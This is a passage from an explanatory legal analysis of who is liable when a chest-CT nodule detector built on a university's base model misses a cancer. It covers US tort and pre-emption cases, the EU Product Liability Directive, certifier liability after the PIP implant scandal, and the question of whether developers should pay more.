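Even the best detector misses some nodules, so the patient has to show that the fault in the base weights caused this miss. Suppose Company A's detector misses 5% of nodules on most scanners and 20% on the make of scanner used for her. The fault then accounts for three-quarters of the misses on those scanners, so there is a 75% chance that it caused hers. American civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so she would meet that standard. If the fault raised the miss rate only from 5% to 8%, the chance would be 37.5% and she would probably lose, even though the fault had certainly harmed some patients.

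She must also show that an alert would have changed her care. If radiologists act on only 60% of correct alerts, her 75% falls to 45%. A certificate with results for each scanner could give either side useful figures, but the experts would have to repeat the tests on Company A's fine-tuned weights, which is possible only if Company A has kept the exact version used on her scan.

Finally, earlier treatment might not have saved her. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed an English patient's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long anyway. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed such a claim in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). The patient had a 37.5% chance of survival when his doctor was negligent, and his family received 37.5% of the full damages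 for his death.

### The radiologist and the hospital

The radiologist's duty is to read the scan competently, with or without software. A certificate on the base weights does little to help the radiologist's defence, because it does not show that the finished detector was reliable enough to depend on. It could hurt that defence if it listed the weakness on these scanners and the radiologist knew about it.

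In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer. About 79% sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the cancer, 64% if the tool had missed it too, and 65% if there was no tool. Reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial, but the result suggests that a radiologist who misses a cancer is considerably more likely to be found liable if AI flagged it, and gets almost no protection if AI missed it too.

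A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. Many American radiologists are contractors, though, so the patient might also argue that the hospital itself chose or monitored the detector carelessly. The certificate would be some evidence that the hospital chose it carefully. But if the certificate stated that the certifier had tested few scans from the manufacturer of the hospital's machines, the patient's lawyer would ask why nobody tested the detector locally.

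### American claims against the device maker

The patient could sue Company A and argue that the detector's design was defective because the company could reasonably have trained it on more scans from these machines. She could also argue that the company failed to warn radiologists of the weakness. American courts have not fully settled whether software is a "product" for such claims, so she would probably add a negligence claim.

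Company A might reply that the FDA had already reviewed its detector. A 1976 federal law stops states from changing or adding to federal safety requirements for a medical device, and the Supreme Court treats a jury's award of damages as a state requirement. Federal law can therefore block a patient's claim, an effect called pre-emption. The extent of pre-emption depends mostly on the device's route to market.

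In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a pacemaker failed and the patient needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared it through 510(k) review, which compares a new device with those already on sale. The Supreme Court let her sue because the FDA had not required the pacemaker to have any particular design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for a premarket approval.

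In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, so Medtronic could not change its design or label in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a jury could not demand a safer design than the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue over such a device if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty, for example if it made the device differently from the approved design.

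Company A probably used the 510(k) route, so it should expect to defend its detector in court. Company C's position is less certain, because its cancer risk score may have come through De Novo classification. The FDA usually sets "special controls" under that route, which are requirements for a particular type of device. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a federal judge in Louisiana held that such controls for a glucose monitor blocked a patient's claims. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. If they did, Company A might benefit too, since the FDA has set special controls for several types of imaging software.

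The certificate on the university's weights would almost certainly not block any claim. Pre-emption depends on a federal requirement that applies to a device, but a private certifier's standard is not federal and the base model is not a device. An FDA master file would not block claims either, because the agency does not approve its contents. Even a certification scheme run by the FDA might not pre-empt claims, as in *Lohr*, if it only compared a model with its developer's claims. Congress would probably have to create a review as demanding as premarket approval, or write immunity into law, to provide protection like that in *Riegel*.

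Company A could still offer the certificate as evidence that it had been careful, but the judge might exclude it. In a case about pelvic mesh, *In re C.R. Bard* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep the mesh's 510(k) clearance from the jury because clearance was weak evidence of safety and could mislead jurors. A certificate that reported tests on this manufacturer's scanners would be harder to exclude, and more useful to whichever side the results favoured.

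### The model developer as a component supplier

American law is fairly protective of companies that supply parts for other people's products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a component supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective.

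The second rule should not affect a university that only posts its model's weights online, but it might if the university's engineers helped Company A choose its fine-tuning method and alert threshold. The first rule is harder to apply because a base model has no intended use to judge it against. The university could argue that its model had limits but no defect, like a steel that rusts in seawater, and that Company A should have chosen a different model for these scanners.

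A certificate could weaken that defence. If it stated that the model worked well on scans from all the major makers' machines, the patient's lawyer would have a written standard that the model had failed to meet. A certificate that disclosed the weakness would help the university, which could then show that Company A had been warned. The university might also argue that it is not a commercial seller. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to prove negligence.

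At least one court was willing to treat a pretrained model as a component. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over her teenage son's death after he used the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for some of her claims, and let her pursue Google as a component supplier because she alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The ruling came early in the case and rested on her allegations, which had not been proved when the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

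Rulings on diagnostic AI are hard to find, and the best-known recent decision on AI in health care concerns insurance. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), families alleged that the insurer had used an algorithm in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care. A federal judge in Minnesota let them continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, but held that Medicare law blocked most of the others. The case may reveal how the insurer used its software, but it will not settle who is liable when a diagnostic model misses a tumour.

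If the university had submitted a master file that hid the weakness from the FDA, the patient would face another obstacle. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state claims based on deceiving the agency. The patient would therefore have to show that the university had deceived someone else, such as Company A, or had broken a duty that did not depend on the FDA.

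### The 1998 shield for suppliers of implant materials

Congress has protected medical suppliers before. In the 1980s a company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had earned about five cents from the Teflon in each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars defending them. DuPont and other suppliers then became reluctant to sell materials to implant makers, and Congress feared that patients would lose access to pacemakers and artificial joints.

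The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 lets suppliers of raw materials and components for implants get most lawsuits against them dismissed early. A supplier remains liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the specifications in its contract. In some circumstances, a court can bring a negligent supplier back into the case after a verdict to pay part of the damages. The Act does not cover software like Company A's, because a detector that runs on a hospital computer is not an implant.

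The university's position partly resembles DuPont's, because it earns nothing from Company A's detector but one lawsuit could cost it more than the model did. That risk would give the university another reason to keep the model's weights private.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. An implant maker could order Teflon of a stated purity and test what arrived, but Company A downloaded its weights "as is", with no specification they had to meet. A law modeled on the 1998 Act would therefore protect nearly every developer that promised nothing. Congress also acted after suppliers had begun to withdraw, whereas developers such as Google are still releasing medical models. Protecting developers also shifts the loss to somebody else, and if Company A goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, the patient may get no compensation.

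A certificate could supply the missing specification. Congress might protect a developer whose weights matched the certified description, but not one that had misdescribed its training data or hidden a known fault. The RISE Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would similarly protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish model cards and technical specifications and keep them up to date. This seems better than unconditional immunity, though the bill does not require an independent body to check the documents. It would also be sensible to require device makers to carry insurance in exchange, so that protecting the university did not leave patients with nobody to sue.

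### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will make it easier for European patients to claim compensation. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left products from that day under neither set of rules. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. Under the directive, a patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

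Software now counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The European Union adds in the preamble that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, but that "information" and "mere source code" are not products. A developer would seem to have a poor argument that a file of weights is only information once Company A runs the weights inside a detector, because the weights determine what the detector does.

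One missed nodule does not make a detector defective, since nobody can expect it to find them all. A patient would have a much stronger claim if the detector had an undisclosed weakness on a common make of scanner. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so, and a cancer detector arguably belongs in that category. Company A could not avoid liability by listing every possible weakness in its manual, because warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe. The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the company owes the patient either.

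### Makers of components and the open-source exemption

Company A is liable for the whole detector, including the weights it downloaded. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. If Company A had built its detector on MedGemma, the patient could try to sue Google as well. Google could defend itself by proving that Company A's design, such as its fine-tuning or alert threshold, caused the defect. A certificate would help Google by providing a record of how the model behaved before Company A changed it.

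A company that substantially modifies a model without the original maker's involvement and releases the result commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. It has a defence if the defect lies in a part it did not change. A company that added a final layer to frozen weights can easily argue this, but it is very hard to argue if the company retrained all the weights.

The university would probably pay nothing. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting such software in an open repository is not in itself commercial. Company A remains liable for any fault in the software. The exemption protects open research, but it would leave Company A with no claim under the directive against the university, which made the error.

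It is less clear which models qualify for the exemption. The preamble describes software whose source code is open and which anyone may use, change and redistribute. Courts have yet to decide whether weights with undisclosed training data meet that description. The model must also be supplied outside a business activity, so making it free isn't enough. MedGemma would probably fail both conditions, because Google's licence restricts its use and Google is a business. A university that sold a paid version or support contracts might also lose the exemption.

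The hospital that made its own report-drafting tool could be liable for harm without being at fault, even though this is the one chest-CT tool that might get no outside review. An organisation counts as a manufacturer if it makes a product for its own use, even if it is publicly funded. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in *Veedfald* (2001), where a Danish hospital's own flushing fluid ruined a donated kidney. A hospital that only buys a detector is in a different position. In *Dutrueux* (2011), where a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery, the same court held that the directive does not govern a hospital's liability for using someone else's defective product.

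### Evidence, updates and the certificate as a defence

Patients rarely have the documents they need to prove that software is defective. Under the new rules, once the woman shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order Company A to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If Company A refuses, the court must presume that the detector was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the detector broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A failure to keep the logs that the law requires could count as such a breach. Company A can try to rebut either presumption.

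Even with the documents, she may face excessive difficulty in proving her case because the technology is so complex. The European Union gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. If she does face that difficulty, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she would not have to explain how the model works.

Disclosure covers only what the defendant has. Company A cannot hand over the university's training records if it never received them, and the university, if exempt, would not be a defendant. But Company A would have the certifier's report. A detailed report that helped Company A choose a good model could also help a patient prove that the company had ignored a known weakness.

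Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. That defence does not apply to defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control, or by a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If Company A agrees to let a supplier update a hosted model without notice, it shares responsibility for the results. If the university releases better weights, that does not by itself prove that the old ones, or the detectors built on them, were defective.

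A detector sold before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification makes it a new product. Heavy retraining in 2027 could therefore bring it under the new rules. Retraining that the company planned for in its original risk assessment may not count as a substantial modification.

The certificate is not a defence in itself. Company A could use it to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault given the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a defence in most of the EU. However, the standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what Company A or the certifier knew, so one published study of the weakness could defeat the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Germany is keeping this defence and Finland will continue to exclude it.

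A patient normally has three years to sue from when she should have known of the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A careful device maker would keep every released version of its model's weights for that long.

### How far EU countries have enacted the rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. As of 4 December, Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government had not yet put a bill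 before parliament.

The delay matters because one private party generally cannot sue another under a directive until the country enacts it. Until then, a Spanish patient would have to rely on the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Under those rules, Company A could still dispute whether software is a product.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal covered claims based on fault, such as one against a hospital that used AI carelessly. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.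 The woman's claims against the radiologist, the hospital and the certifier therefore still depend on ordinary national law.

### Certifiers and the breast-implant rulings

The best guide to a certifier's liability in Europe is the scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had audited PIP's quality system. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that unannounced visits or a check of the company's delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

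In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later because TÜV Rheinland had received no evidence that the device might not meet the requirements.

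Later rulings were less favorable to certifiers. In 2020 the same German court held, in a case brought by a health insurer, that a notified body can be liable to patients if it breaches its duties. It sent the case back to a lower court. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Courts in the two countries thus reached different results on much the same fraud. The current Medical Device Regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, so a notified body that skipped them would now have a weaker defense.

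A certifier of base weights would not be a notified body, and a court might find that it owed patients no duty. If it did owe one, its liability would depend largely on the wording of the certificate. A certifier that tested 30 scans from the manufacturer in the woman's case would be at serious risk of liability if it wrote "works with all major scanners". It would probably be safe if it wrote "too few scans from this manufacturer to judge", and that warning might have prevented the injury.

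Certifiers of software can also use file hashes to detect whether a developer has swapped the approved weights. TÜV Rheinland had no equivalent check, so PIP could show auditors the approved silicone and put something else in the implants. Hashes would not reveal a false account of the training data, but a patient suing the certifier would still have to show that it had missed some sign that the account was false.

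In the United States, someone who agrees to do safety work for one party can be liable to others if they do the work carelessly and somebody relies on it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes she had bought relying on the magazine's seal of approval. The CT patient never saw the certificate, so she would have to argue that Company A relied on it and tested less as a result.

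Damages could be far larger than a certifier's fees. If a fault in the base weights injured 100 patients and each won $500,000, the total would be $50 million, more than 160 times the hypothetical $300,000 price of an assessment. Certifiers would need insurance, which notified bodies already have to carry, or a legal limit on their liability. A low limit would make certification cheaper but weaken one of the few financial reasons certifiers have to be strict with the developers who pay them.

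### Disclaimers and indemnities

Developers' contracts mostly affect who bears the cost after the patient has been paid. In Europe, no contract can limit what a liable company owes an injured person under the directive. Suppose an injured patient wins €600,000 over a detector built on MedGemma and collects it all from Google. MedGemma's licence makes users cover such costs, so Google could try to recover the money from Company A. If Company A were bankrupt, Google would bear the loss.

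Under the directive, a small software company that supplies a component can have the device maker agree in advance not to seek repayment from it for damages paid to a patient. The patient can still sue the small company directly.

A developer that says its model is not for clinical use may find it easier to argue that Company A's design was at fault. That argument is weaker if the developer also advertises medical uses, because European courts must consider how a company presents its product and what uses it could reasonably foresee. In the United States, a disclaimer will often stop Company A from recovering its losses from the developer, but it has less effect on a claim by a patient who never agreed to it.

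Hospitals should read their own contracts for the same reason. If Company A's sales agreement makes the hospital responsible for all clinical use, the hospital could end up paying for a fault that neither it nor Company A could see.

### Should developers pay more?

Healthcare providers told the FDA in October 2026 comments, reported by Vaidya, that they would like to move more of this responsibility to technology companies. Later that month the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, published a framework on who should answer for failures of clinical AI, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). It gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that protecting patients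 requires each of them to be accountable for its own part.

Doctors have an obvious interest in holding developers liable, but the argument for doing so is sound when only the developer can see the fault. No radiologist could have known that the university's training data included few scans from one manufacturer. The argument is much weaker when a radiologist dismisses a correct alert. The effect also depends on who counts as the developer. Company A already has to show that its detector is safe, so holding it responsible would change little, but extending that duty to the university would change a great deal.

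The FDA cannot change state injury law, but it could impose new duties on device makers, and patients could then cite a breach of those duties in court. For a device with premarket approval, a claim based on such a breach might be the only kind that *Riegel* allows.

Developers of general-purpose models have mostly asked for fewer duties, as the Consumer Technology Association did when it sought an exemption from the FDA's quality rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber was writing about regulation, but developers could make the same argument about lawsuits. The argument would be serious coming from a university that earns nothing from its model. It is less persuasive from a large company that promotes its model for medical use, can afford insurance, and knows more about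 the training data than anyone it supplies.
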